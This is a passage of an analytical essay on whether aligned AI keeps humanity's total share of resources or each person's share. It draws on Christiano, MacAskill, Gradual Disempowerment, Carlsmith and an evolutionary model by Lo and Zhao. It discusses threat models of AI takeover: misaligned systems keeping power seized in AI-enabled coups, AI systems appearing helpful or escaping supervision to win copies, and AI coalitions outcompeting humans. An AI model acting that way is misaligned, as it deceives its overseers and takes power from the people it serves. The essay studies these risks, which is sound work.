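Even if most rulers were kind, Ben would have no remedy against one who wasn't. This is a good reason to prevent anyone from holding all the power, but it isn't a reason to keep Ann at exactly 60% and Ben at 39%. Someone who cares only about the human total can also accept it. The commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who stage such a coup must trust their AI systems to seize power for them and can't easily use humans to keep those systems in check. If the systems are misaligned, they can keep the power they seized.

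### Each AI system serves its own owner

An aligned AI takes its instructions from a user or an owner, and humanity as a whole doesn't own one. An AI will copy a rival's strategy only if an owner orders it to.

In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill describes what could happen if one company or country builds superintelligence first. The builders have to decide whose orders or which written principles the system will follow. The obvious choice is to give their own governing board the final word, at least wherever the principles are unclear. If the system's labour soon makes up more than 99% of the economy, the board can then decide what happens to everyone else, including whether to share the technology or hand control to elected leaders.

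Taylor's theorems require Ann and Ben to have the same list of actions, and they don't if Ann has the best AI in the world and Ben has a limited consumer version. 80,000 Hours gives an invented example in which, by 2032, only people with connections to the government's AI council or the major AI companies can use the most advanced systems. When a company called Apex wants to merge with a rival, ordinary citizens ask their AI advisers whether it should. The advisers are mostly weaker versions of the two companies' own models, and they argue persuasively for the merger. Someone in Ben's position would be relying on his competitor's AI for advice about how to compete.

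People who have only their labour to sell are in a worse position, because they have nothing to invest and so can't copy an investor's strategy. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, and argues that power would become concentrated anyway. Workers now receive about 55% of GDP. If AI replaces them, more of that income goes to the owners of capital, a much smaller group. Competition may decide whether AI developers, chip makers or the firms that use AI get the profits, but in every case the profits go to owners of capital.

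The main reply is that good representation could become cheap. Ann can afford better lawyers and fund managers than Ben today, but an AI system that does their work could serve millions of people at once, so Ann would lose much of this advantage. Ben could also pool his savings with other people's and have one capable system invest for them all, without owning a data centre. 80,000 Hours suggests that if competition between AI companies stays strong, consumers will get better and better models, which could narrow the gaps between people.

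This would help anyone who has some savings and can buy an AI nearly as good as the best. But the best may not be for sale, since companies already use some models they haven't released to the public. And even perfect access to AI doesn't help a person with no savings until someone gives them something to invest. So people need a minimum share and access to capable AI, but the argument doesn't determine how large each share should be beyond that.

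### Shares held by values instead of people

Christiano hoped that the universe's resources would serve human purposes, but humans have many purposes, and some of them conflict. His accounting rule, from the 2014 essay *Machine intelligence and capital*, therefore counts the resources that serve each value, whoever owns them. He describes people and organisations as "soups of potentially conflicting values". A value can be an ethical theory such as utilitarianism or one person's self-interest. He suspects that idealistic values would get only a small part of the total.

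Suppose Ann spends 40 of her 60 points on her family and 20 on wildlife conservation. Ben spends 30 of his 39 points on his own comfort and 9 on conservation. The last column of the table shows what happens if an advertiser persuades Ben to spend all 39 on himself.

| | Start | Ann takes over Ben's conservation fund and keeps it running | Ben spends the fund on himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By owner** | | | |
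| Ann | 60 | 69 | 60 |
| Ben | 39 | 30 | 39 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **By value** | | | |
| Ann's family | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Ben's comfort | 30 | 30 | 39 |
| Wildlife | 29 | 29 | 20 |
| The AI's goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When Ann takes over the fund, Ben loses nearly a quarter of what he owns, but every value keeps its share. When Ben changes his spending, both owners keep their shares, but wildlife loses almost a third of its resources.

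Counting by value therefore weakens the individual reading for causes that people share. If Ann will look after wildlife as well as Ben does, the wildlife will fare about equally well whichever of them owns the fund. But resources serve Ben's comfort only if Ben benefits from them, so for self-interest, counting by value is nearly the same as counting by person.

The collective reading changes too, because resources can now count towards the human total even if their owner isn't human. If an AI acting on its own spent its 1% on conservation, that 1% would count, since many humans value wildlife. But the total still doesn't depend on how many people hold each value. If Ann spent 99% of the world's resources on statues of herself, the total would still be 99%, because she would be serving a human value.

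Preserving each value's share also has a drawback, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. If Ben stopped caring about wildlife after years of careful thought, this would count as a loss under a rule that protected each value's share, even though Ben would be content.

### Would people agree after reflection?

If everyone would want the same things after thinking for long enough, it would matter much less whose share survives, because Ann would use her 99% much as Ben would have used it. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill examine this idea in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They write that if it were right, even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of producing an excellent future. A surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this.

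*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* sets out and questions an argument for convergence that Michael Smith gave in 1994. Smith thought people had come to agree more about morality over time. He believed the best explanation was that they were gradually discovering moral truths that weren't obvious, and that fully rational people would all want to act on.

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer other explanations for the agreement. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that industrialised first or won major wars happened to hold them. These values may also suit economies that depend on skilled workers, in which case they could become less common once AI does the work. Outside pressure can change beliefs too. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

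People also agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may not last once technology can provide as much of them as anyone wants. One person might then want a life of uninterrupted bliss and another a life in which they achieve their goals, and these could look very different. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same place and walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles, a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart.

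Convergence would make Ann's rule safe only if she found the right values and also acted on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that both will happen, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth may be so strange and demanding that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there aren't, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same values. Even two people who decide to produce as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of mind should have them.

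Wealth might make people more generous, since someone with a billion times more money than they need can help others with almost no personal sacrifice. The very rich have shown little sign of this so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return would earn $800 billion a year. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

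This is strong evidence against relying on one ruler to reach the right values, though it doesn't show that people's values will always diverge. MacAskill himself thinks it's more useful to act as if broad agreement were possible, partly because people could do more good if it is.

### What people with different values can trade

People who never agree may still be able to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant human civilisation in the Milky Way, while a small group wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the small group could take all the other galaxies humanity can reach. Both would get nearly everything they want, although their shares would be extremely unequal.

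If Ben's wishes are modest, he can do very well with far less than 39%, and he might gladly sell the rest. An exact share would be worth more to him to trade than to keep. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend giving at least a small fraction of all resources to views that are easy to satisfy, because this takes so little from the others.

Trade helps less when two people want to use the same resources in incompatible ways. If Ann and Ben worship different gods and each wants as many galaxies as possible devoted to their own, neither has much to offer the other. Ben's success would then depend almost entirely on how much he owned at the start. The case for protecting the size of his share is strongest here, but it applies equally to Ann and gives no reason to think that 60 and 39 are the right numbers.

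Threats could also make trade dangerous. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless Ben, who does care, hands over his property. Ben might lose most of what he has even if nobody carried out the threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this a serious problem and aren't sure that a legal system could prevent it. They also warn that if only a few people hold power, there may be no one to bargain for the best values, and that under majority rule the majority could ban things that only a minority cares about. Ben therefore needs enough property to bargain with and some protection against being outvoted or threatened.

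### Why people would join a human coalition

Christiano treats the humans as a coalition against the AI, but people usually want something in return for joining a coalition. In Taylor's password game, the 48 people left out of the winning coalition have no reason to help it.

Suppose that if Ann and Ben work together, they keep their 99%. If they can't agree, the AI takes advantage of the conflict, and Ann expects 55%, Ben 20% and the AI 25%. Ben won't accept less than 20, and Ann won't give him more than 44, because then she would have less than 55 left. If they have equal bargaining skill and value each percentage point equally, the standard solution that John Nash proposed in 1950 splits the gain from cooperation evenly:

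$$b = d_B + \frac{99-d_A-d_B}{2},$$

where b is Ben's share under the agreement and d_A and d_B are what Ann and Ben expect without one. Ben gets 20 + 12 = 32, and Ann gets 67. Ben's original 39 is also a possible deal, but so is 21.

Suppose AI has replaced Ben's workers and soldiers, and Ann can manage almost as well without him. Without an agreement, Ann expects 90%, Ben 2% and the AI 8%. Ann will now offer Ben at most 9%, and splitting the gain evenly leaves him with 5.5%. She would rather do without him than promise him 39%. Ann's need for Ben protected him, and automation can take that need away. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about strikes and uprisings, which lose their power once machines do the work and the fighting.

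MacAskill applies this reasoning to countries in *How to Make the Future Better*. He suggests that China might let the United States develop superintelligence alone if the US made believable promises to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty. He thinks the deal would also serve America's interest, because 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The expected share is 80% either way, so the deal should appeal to a government that wants security and prosperity for its citizens, but not to someone who values every galaxy equally.

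MacAskill's historical example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent terms five years later, and brought those terms into force four years after that. Countries outside the US were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. They expected another chance to negotiate, so they didn't need a guarantee of a permanent fixed share.

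A chance to renegotiate does little for members who have lost their leverage by then. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have a strong position for now, because they supply essential parts of the chip industry and new factories take a long time to build. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligence might make unbreakable contracts possible. If so, weaker countries could make their protection last, but they would have to sign while they still had something to offer.

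An obvious objection is that a coalition doesn't need everyone. Governments collect taxes and conscript soldiers without each citizen's consent, and a large enough majority can hold off a small AI without help from the people it leaves out. If those people can't harm the majority and have nothing it needs, it may offer them nothing. They could seek a deal with the AI instead, which would give the majority a reason to offer them more, but they would have to trust the AI to keep its word.

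### A floor, a voice or an exact share

None of the four arguments requires Ben to keep exactly 39%. He needs some property and access to good AI to benefit from strategy-stealing himself. He may need a small or large share to pursue what he values, depending on what that is and who else wants the same resources. A coalition has to offer him at least what he could get without it, which might be 20% or 2%. These requirements are all minimums, but they vary widely.

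The danger of a single ruler is mainly a reason for each person to have a voice. In its text for Claude, quoted in *Constitutional adapters*, Anthropic is reasonably optimistic about a world with advanced technology and a balance of power "roughly comparable to today's". Ann and Ben could move from 60 and 39 to 65 and 34 without upsetting a rough balance. At 98 and 1, Ben might still live comfortably, but he would have little power to stop Ann from doing anything.

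People can be guaranteed a generous minimum income without having a real say in how their country is run. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future America in which elections continue and voters, content because they are getting rich, choose whoever promises them the most material benefits. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy, what it invests in and what its citizens hear. Those voters would have no way to defend their income if the oligarchs decided to stop paying it.

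## The argument that neither kind of share would last

In the examples so far, owners control what they own. The oligarchs in Hadshar's future America can stop paying everyone else because they still control their own wealth. Several writers doubt that such control would last, because they think people who contribute nothing to the economy will lose control of it, however much they own. If so, it hardly matters whether a promise covers humanity's total or each person's part.

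These writers expect human work to stop mattering to production. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. Output keeps growing as people build more computers, so the fraction of income that goes to workers approaches zero. Most people then have to live on what they own or what others give them.

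### Owners who add nothing to production

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that humans could start with all the capital and still lose control. His main example, which *Gradual Disempowerment* cites, is the English landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the most important form of capital, and aristocrats owned most of it and dominated politics. Factories and railways needed huge investments, so landowners seemed ideally placed to own the new economy too, but within one or two centuries they had become minor figures.

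Millidge gives several reasons. Factories replaced farmland as the most valuable assets, and things that nobody can buy yet could replace today's. Investors who try to own a little of everything through a stock-market index would miss much of the growth in a technological revolution, because it goes to new companies and an index consists of established ones. Some new companies also need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the gains.

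Owners also know less about a business than the people who run it. A landowner knew roughly what a field would yield and could charge a tenant farmer nearly all the surplus as rent. He couldn't do this to an industrialist, because only the industrialist knew what a factory on the same land would earn. Human investors would have the same difficulty with independent AI systems, which could keep part of the profits and reinvest them.

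Millidge thinks that even a 1% leak of this kind would eventually leave humans with almost nothing. How long it takes depends on the size of the leak. Suppose all capital earns a return g in each period, humans lose a fraction ℓ of their return to AI systems, and the AI systems keep everything they earn. If humans begin with the share h₀, then after n periods they have

$$h_n = h_0\left(\frac{1+(1-\ell)g}{1+g}\right)^n.$$

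If the economy doubles in each period (g = 1), a 1% leak multiplies the human share by 0.995 each time. The share would halve after 138 doublings, when the economy would be more than 10⁴¹ times its original size. A 50% leak would reduce it by 94% in ten doublings. Millidge believes that incumbents have usually captured less than half of new value, so the 50% leak is closer to what he has in mind. The argument is alarming if leaks are that large, but not if they are around 1%.

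The aristocrats' individual shares collapsed as they lost out to industrialists, but industrialists were also human, so humanity's total stayed at 100%. New kinds of capital and poor investments therefore threaten individual shares first. The total falls only if the shares people lose go to AI systems that work for themselves. Millidge would try to prevent such systems from arising. He would allow AI that does limited tasks for people, but not AI that can support itself and pursue its own long-term goals.

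Aligned AI would also give owners a completely loyal workforce, which no aristocrat had. If the aristocrats had owned 60% of the capital and had the same loyalty from 60% of all engineers and managers, they would have found the new industries as quickly as their rivals did, and their managers would have withheld nothing from them. Millidge's argument is therefore strongest when alignment is imperfect. Even then, he doesn't expect people to be poor, since an aristocrat's descendant with modern medicine may live better than a powerful lord once did.

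### An economy, a culture and a state that don't need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies similar reasoning to whole institutions. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have a less visible influence, because institutions can't function without people and so have to meet at least some of their needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may matter more.

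Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does the work, companies no longer need to pay people and have fewer human customers to please. A company that waits for human approval will lose business to one that lets AI make decisions faster. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which would make people less useful even before AI can do their jobs.

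Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers used to weaken as they lost out to other communities. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology can survive without healthy human followers. Governments have also needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Where this need is weaker, as in states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, citizens take less part in politics and rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

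A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. People would depend on the government for their income at a time when it no longer depended on their taxes. A country could also restrict AI, but countries that didn't might overtake it.

This is why they don't think aligning each AI system with its user is enough. Suppose every system does exactly what its user asks. A company's AI helps it replace its staff and lobby against regulation, and a ministry's AI helps it govern with less public involvement. None of the users wants a society that ignores people, but each has a reason to take another step like these, and those who refuse fall behind.

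Ben would notice this long before Ann. He would lose his wages, the power to strike and much of the value of his vote, while Ann would still own her companies. Individual shares therefore disappear first, and humanity's total could stay at 99% for a long time. The total falls only when AI systems also stop using Ann's property for her purposes.

In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter asked when the process it describes becomes a loss of power by humanity instead of a concentration of power among some humans. Shareholders already know very little about what their companies do, but the companies still mostly act in their interests. The commenter expected AI-run companies to return most of their surplus to shareholders too. If Ann's companies stopped serving her, their AI systems would not be doing what she wants, so they would be misaligned by Christiano's definition.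 A world with well-aligned AI might therefore be terrible for Ben without being dangerous for Ann.

This is a good reply about Ann's money but a weaker one about her goals. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, an essay from February 2026, Kulveit compares people among far more capable AI systems to five-year-olds. Parents can usually change what a small child wants, often just by explaining consequences or offering a new experience. Other people's AI systems might change what Ann wants in the same way. Her own AI would still obey her, and her 60% would still count as hers, but that share might go to purposes she would once have rejected.

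*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic because a slow problem leaves time to respond. It argues that people will understand the problem better once it begins and can use powerful AI to help solve it. It also argues that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Both points are reasonable, but people must be willing and still able to respond. By the time the problem is obvious, Ben may have little influence left, and Ann may see nothing to complain about.

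### Would property survive superintelligence?

Ann can own 60% of the world only if something stops others from taking it. Around the start of 2026, after Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel described a future in which owners of capital get nearly everything, several people who work on AI risk disputed that ownership would still matter by then. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that human property law is not a law of physics and asked why a superintelligence would care about it. Oliver Habryka added that property rights had not held up through changes of this size in the past.

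Kulveit makes a similar point in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. A property right is often a row in a database that a government or company runs. It protects the owner only while the state has enough force to uphold it, can detect violations and wants to act on them. Most economic models simply assume all this. Kulveit adds that if a forecast relies on ten such assumptions and each has a 60% chance of being right, the whole forecast has only a 0.6% chance. (This treats the assumptions as independent and takes the forecast to fail if even one of them is wrong.)

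An unaligned superintelligence that ignored property would take from both Ann and Ben, so neither humanity's total share nor each person's part would be preserved. If it obeyed its developer's board, as in MacAskill's scenario, the board might not honour even Ann's shares in the company. In that case, humanity's total would be preserved but each person's part would not.

Scott Alexander also thinks people worry too much about who will own the future. In his Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he describes rule by oligarchs as "a tiny shoreline" between human extinction and abundance for everybody.

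On the other side, Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AI systems might protect human property for selfish reasons. The other 49 states could change the Constitution, take all of Alaska's wealth (about $1 trillion, not counting federal property) and easily win the war that followed. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because everyone would wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. He therefore proposes letting AI systems earn wages and own property. In a February 2026 interview on AXRP, he argued that such AIs would come to rely on the property system and wouldn't want to undermine it by robbing humans, even if they didn't like people or need human labour.

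Assadi recognises three ways this could fail. One AI could become so powerful that it needed no one else, many AI systems could coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rules, or they could agree to respect only property owned by AI. He gave a 5% to 10% chance that AI would improve its own software explosively, which might produce a single dominant system.

A rule that protects only AI property is plausible, because people have made similar rules. The United States took the Cherokees' land despite its treaties with them, while white Americans' property remained secure. Assadi replies that this harmed the United States, since other tribes had less reason to trust its offers and its wars with them got worse. He also expects it to be harder to separate human property from AI property if many kinds of AI gradually join organisations that include people. Rich humans would have a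 strong interest in keeping the existing rules, and could order aligned police and military systems to enforce them. Legal order could therefore last through a slow transition, but these arguments give little reason to expect it to survive a sudden one.

Even secure property does not guarantee anyone a constant share, because AI-owned wealth could grow faster than human wealth. Assadi's proposal makes theft less likely, but it also gives AI systems a legal way to gain a larger share.

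### Values that win by being ruthless or fast

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what could go wrong even if everyone had aligned AI. He separates labour from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a security guard to protect the children, the guard does the work, but it still serves the parent's love for them. Similarly, people could lose every job to AI and still have AI systems competing on their behalf. Christiano's argument requires these systems to do as well as any rival, and Carlsmith doubts that they always could.

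His main example is a race to settle the universe against "locusts", agents that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a galaxy lets its owner reach the next one 1% faster. Humans wouldn't do this, because they want to use the galaxy. An AI that wants to make paperclips also needs the material, so it and humans could agree not to waste galaxies. No such agreement is possible with locusts, because they want to burn resources. If their territory grew by 1% more than the humans' at every step, they would go from 1% of the total to half of it in about 460 steps.

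Less extreme values could have advantages too. Agents that never ask whether their plans are good may act sooner than agents that do. Some may not mind if their successors have different values, and so use no resources to prevent it. Others may accept a strategy that causes great suffering. A person with an aligned AI could copy any of these methods, but only by giving up some of what made winning worthwhile.

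How bad this would be depends partly on whether settled galaxies are easy to defend. A commenter on the talk put the chance that they are at about 80%, and so expected unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by only about 20%. Carlsmith is less confident that anyone knows. He thinks the best futures probably require some limits on competition, at least to restrain locusts. He also finds those limits frightening, because an authority strong enough to stop anyone from creating locusts might become a tyranny.

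A reckless person could also tell an aligned AI to expand at any cost, so the shares of people with more cautious values are the first at risk. They would lose resources to another human, which would leave the total that humans own unchanged. That total would shrink only if an AI that valued expansion at any cost won resources for itself.

### When human control of AI ends

Carlsmith mentions that competition could favour locust-like values, but he doesn't model how AI systems would come to have them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study how competition among AI systems could gradually replace helpful ones with selfish ones. In their model, some systems become more common because their behaviour leads to more copies of them, even if no AI wants to reproduce.

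Each copy can either spend a fraction c of its resources on a service to people or spend everything on making more copies. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour "aligned", but this report calls it "helpful" because Christiano defines alignment differently. In each cycle of training and deployment, a failure hits every copy in a model family at once with probability p. People then restore helpful copies with probability s and selfish ones with probability 1 − s. Helping people therefore leaves a copy with fewer resources for copying in normal times, but improves its chance of being restored after a failure.

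Let h_A be the AI family's ability to restore its own copies and h_H the human ability to restore them. If people offer no other reward and s is greater than ½, the fraction of helpful behaviour that gives the family the fastest long-run growth is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c}-(1-p)\,\frac{(1-s)+h_A/h_H}{2s-1},$$

or the nearest value between 0 and 1 if the formula gives a result outside that range. With p = 2%, c = 10%, perfect targeting by humans (s = 1) and no self-repair, this is 20%. If AI systems become a tenth as good as humans at restoring copies, it drops to about 10%. Once they are a little over a fifth as good, competition favours no helpful behaviour at all.

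People may not survive if AI is only somewhat helpful. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity increases human population growth and selfish activity reduces it. If the two effects are equally strong and AI's influence grows without limit, more than half of AI activity has to be helpful. If less than half is, and AI can outgrow humans without their help, the human population shrinks towards zero. AI systems that can't repair themselves are less dangerous, because they start to fail as the people who maintain them disappear.

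People can also decide, for a time, which systems may copy themselves. Strict rules can backfire if people sometimes misjudge AI behaviour, because a system may do better by appearing helpful or escaping supervision than by being helpful. In one example, helpful systems win only if those judged selfish lose between 12% and 56% of their new copies. A lighter penalty favours openly selfish systems, and a heavier one favours systems that merely look helpful.

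Suppose the rules work and then end, and people afterwards restore helpful and selfish copies equally often. Helpful copies still spend resources on the service and get nothing extra for it. If the service takes 5% of their resources each cycle and there are 50 cycles in a human generation, the ratio of helpful to selfish copies falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its original level in one generation. If 99% of copies were fully helpful at first and the rest fully selfish, the helpful fraction would be 88% after one generation, 37% after two and 4% after three.

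The decline can be much slower if people go on favouring helpful systems. In three simulations of this kind, average helpfulness was still at least 87% after one human generation, and the median time to settle near the long-run level ranged from 12 to 45 generations. But Lo and Zhao point out that people may not keep up the effort. Checking AI behaviour takes work, while everybody may benefit from the results, so people who leave it to others can do better than those who do it.

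The model is a warning about the human total, because it treats humans as one population, with no separate owners like Ann and Ben. It counts people and AI systems, not property. In the model, both populations can grow forever while humans become an ever smaller fraction of the whole. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The erosion result applies only after people have given up control over which systems make copies, so it is mainly a reason not to give up that control just because AI has behaved well so far.

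### How the richest could keep their shares while humanity's falls

The leak in Millidge's argument can differ from person to person. Suppose all capital earns the same return before the leak, and the economy keeps doubling. Ann has excellent aligned AI and loses nothing to AI systems that work for themselves, while Ben can't supervise his investments and loses half of his return to such systems.

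| Doublings | Ann | Ben | AI | Human total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 99% |
| 1 | 60% | 29.3% | 10.8% | 89.3% |
| 5 | 60% | 9.3% | 30.7% | 69.3% |
| 10 | 60% | 2.2% | 37.8% | 62.2% |

After ten doublings, humanity has lost more than a third of its share. Ann has lost none of hers, but Ben has not kept his, so neither the total nor each person's part has been preserved. The result would be the same if Ann stood for a few hundred billionaires and Ben for everyone else.

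If the largest owners keep control of their AI, as the commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* expected, their shares may be safe, but humanity's total could still decline. Ann is best able to stop the decline but has little reason to. If AI systems can pay more than Ben for her land and energy, she may even prefer them to him as customers.

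## Can humans keep a joint share while competing with one another?

Ann and Ben compete for customers, land and energy, both with each other and with any unaligned AI. Whether they can keep their joint 99% depends largely on whether big owners grow faster than small ones.

If all property grows at the same rate, regardless of how much each person owns, everyone's share stays the same. Ann keeps 60%, Ben keeps 39% and the AI keeps 1%. Nobody has to join forces to keep their share, and the individual and collective readings are equivalent. The two readings differ once larger owners have an advantage over smaller ones.

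### What an advantage of size does to the shares

A simple model shows how. Raise each holder's share to a power r, and let the results determine how the world is divided at the next step:

$$s_i(1)=\frac{s_i(0)^r}{\sum_j s_j(0)^r}.$$

When r is 1, nothing changes. When r is above 1, large holders gain on small ones. With r = 2, a single step takes Ann from 60% to 70.3% and Ben from 39% to 29.7%, and leaves the AI with almost nothing. The human total goes up, but Ben loses nearly a quarter of his share, so the result satisfies the collective reading but not the individual one.

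Most people own far less than Ben or than an AI that owns 1% of the world. Suppose 9,900 people own 0.01% each. The table shows humanity's total after one step if these people stay separate, form 99 funds of 100 people each, or put everything into one fund.

| How people hold their 99% | No advantage of size (r = 1) | Slight advantage (r = 1.1) | Strong advantage (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 separate owners | 99% | 98.4% | 49.7% |
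| 99 equal funds | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| One fund | 99% | 99.4% | 99.99% |

If people stay separate, a strong advantage of size gives the AI half the world after one step and leaves humans with about 0.01% after two. The 99 funds keep the human total at 99% whatever r is, because each fund is as large as the AI. But to keep that joint share, the 100 people in each fund have given control of their individual shares to one manager.

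The copying policy in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* requires coordination only within teams as large as the opponent. But if eight billion people owned equal parts of the 99%, each team would have to pool the property of about 81 million people, nearly the population of Germany, to match the AI's.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai gave a reason to expect AGI to increase the advantage of size. Many industries already reward size, yet companies tend to stop growing at a certain point. Dai attributed this to the cost of getting people with different interests to work together, which rises faster than the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs who might disagree, while a thousand form almost 500,000. If every worker were an AI that did what the chief executive wanted, most of this cost would disappear and the company could keep growing.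 Dai saw no reason, if output were all that mattered, not to have copies of one AI run everything. He thought some countries might therefore nationalise all their productive resources and put them under a single AI, which would let them outcompete countries that didn't.

This argument has no measurements behind it, and nobody knows what r would be in such an economy. It also doesn't show which country would win, because if many countries have similar AI, each can reorganise itself in the same way, and small countries can merge their industries. But it does suggest that aligned AI could itself increase the pressure on small owners to combine, because obedient workers make very large organisations efficient.

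Competition among humans can also simply waste resources. If humans start with a total share H and burn a fraction b of it in fighting one another, while the AI keeps everything it has, the human share becomes

$$\frac{H(1-b)}{1-Hb}.$$

If humans start with 99% of all wealth and an AI with 1%, humans could waste half of what they own and still hold 98% of what remained. They would have to waste about 99% of it before the AI caught up with them. Waste is more dangerous when the AI starts with a larger share. Humans who start with 80% and waste half of it are left with two thirds of the remaining total.

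### Why 99 groups may not act as one

Humans have to agree with one another to pool their shares. Christiano worries that a coalition of AI systems with simple goals might be able to act together when 99 human groups could not.

Suppose five AI systems and 95 human groups each own 1% of the world. A new kind of power station would double its investors' wealth, but building one takes 5% of the world's present resources. The five AI systems pool their resources and build one. The human groups argue about who would be in charge and build none. The AI systems now own 10 units of wealth to the humans' 95, so their share has risen from 5% to 9.5%. If they can double their wealth four more times while the humans keep arguing, they will own 63%. If the humans had formed 19 teams of five, everyone's wealth would have doubled and no share would have changed.

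The humans in this example are just as good at running power stations, but they lose because they can't agree. A goal such as making as many paperclips as possible can be stated in one sentence, and two AI systems that share it have nothing to bargain over. Dai has suggested that even AI systems with different goals might merge them, for instance by building a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of both. People can't do this, partly because they haven't worked out what they want and partly because they can't prove to one another that they would keep their promises once they controlled the joint property.

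Human groups with aligned AI might negotiate much better than they do now, and real AI systems might have complicated goals and no reason to trust one another. Coordination also matters more in some contests than in others. In the odd-man-out game that Buck and colleagues analysed, two humans who fail to coordinate against an AI miss a possible gain but still expect two thirds of the total. In the power-station example, the humans lose part of the share they started with.

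Christiano suggests that human groups could draw lots, divide the proceeds of a joint effort equally, or vote. People can use these methods without first agreeing on what the future should look like.

### Drawing lots

Suppose 99 people own 1% of the world each, and an AI owns the last 1%. The people put all their property into one pot and draw lots for it. Each has a 1 in 99 chance of winning 99%, so each person's expected share is

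$$\frac{1}{99}\times 99\% = 1\%,$$

exactly what they had before. The human total is certain to be 99%. The winner can act as decisively as the AI, with no committee to consult. But 98 people end up with nothing, so, as when Ann and Ben drew lots, the individual reading holds only in expectation.

Most people would hate this bargain. Suppose a person with x percent of the world has well-being of 1 − e⁻ˣ, a curve of the same shape as the human payoff in Mohseni's model. Keeping 1% is worth 0.63 to that person, and a lottery ticket is worth 0.01. The ticket is worth as much as a guaranteed share c for which

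$$1-e^{-c}=\frac{1}{99}, \qquad c=\ln\frac{99}{98}\approx 0.0102.$$

Such a person would sooner give away 98% of their property than enter the lottery.

Someone who valued every additional galaxy equally would lose nothing by entering a lottery for them, and the same might be true of an AI with a simple, unlimited goal. AI systems could then settle their disagreements by lottery with little loss, while people would lose a great deal by doing so. This would widen the coordination gap that Christiano worries about.

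Smaller lotteries would do less damage. In the power-station example, people need to combine only in teams of five. If the 95 people formed such teams and each team drew lots, 19 people would win and 76 would lose. More people keep something when the advantage of size is small enough for small teams to match.

Any such lottery also needs someone to enforce it. Everyone may agree beforehand, but after the draw the 98 losers have a strong reason to keep their property. Everyone could transfer their property to a trustee before the draw, but the trustee would then control 99% of the world and might keep it. The losers would be much safer if the draw decided only who managed the property, and everyone kept a right to part of what it earned.

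### Dividing the proceeds and voting

Suppose the 99 people own the pot jointly and each receives a ninety-ninth of the proceeds. Everyone then has a claim to 1% of the world without gambling, and the pot is still large enough to compete. This preserves both the total and each person's part of the income, but not each person's control, because the manager now decides what to do with everyone's property. The loss of control matters less when the proceeds are money, which each person can spend as they like, than when the group faces a choice it can't divide, such as whether to cut down a forest that some members love.

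If Ann starts with more than Ben, dividing the proceeds equally makes them equal at her expense. Dividing the proceeds in proportion to what each put in would leave both with the share they started with.

Ann might refuse even that. With r = 2, she expects 70.3% if she competes with Ben and only about 60.6% if they pool their property and divide the result in proportion. Ben can't pay her enough to change her mind, because they are both already so much larger than the AI that pooling adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the human total. Each of the 9,900 small owners, however, would fall to about 0.005% alone and can keep 0.01% in a fund. So an advantage of size gives small owners a reason to pool with one another and large owners a reason to stay out.

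Voting lets a pool make decisions without unanimous agreement. But if each of 99 people has one vote, any 50 of them could vote to divide everything among themselves. They would get 1.98% each and the other 49 would get nothing, much as in Taylor's password game. If votes depend on property instead, Ann's 60 votes always beat Ben's 39, so his votes have no effect.

The members could require 90 votes out of 99 for any major decision. That would make it much harder to rob a minority, but any ten people could block a decision that the whole pool needed to keep up with the AI. It might be better to let a simple majority make business decisions and require near-unanimity to change anyone's part of the proceeds. Even this works only if the pool's managers and machines follow the rules.

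### When human groups sell to the same AI

Mohseni proves that people gain no bargaining advantage from supplying something an AI needs, such as their labour or the chips they make, if the AI can play suppliers off against one another.

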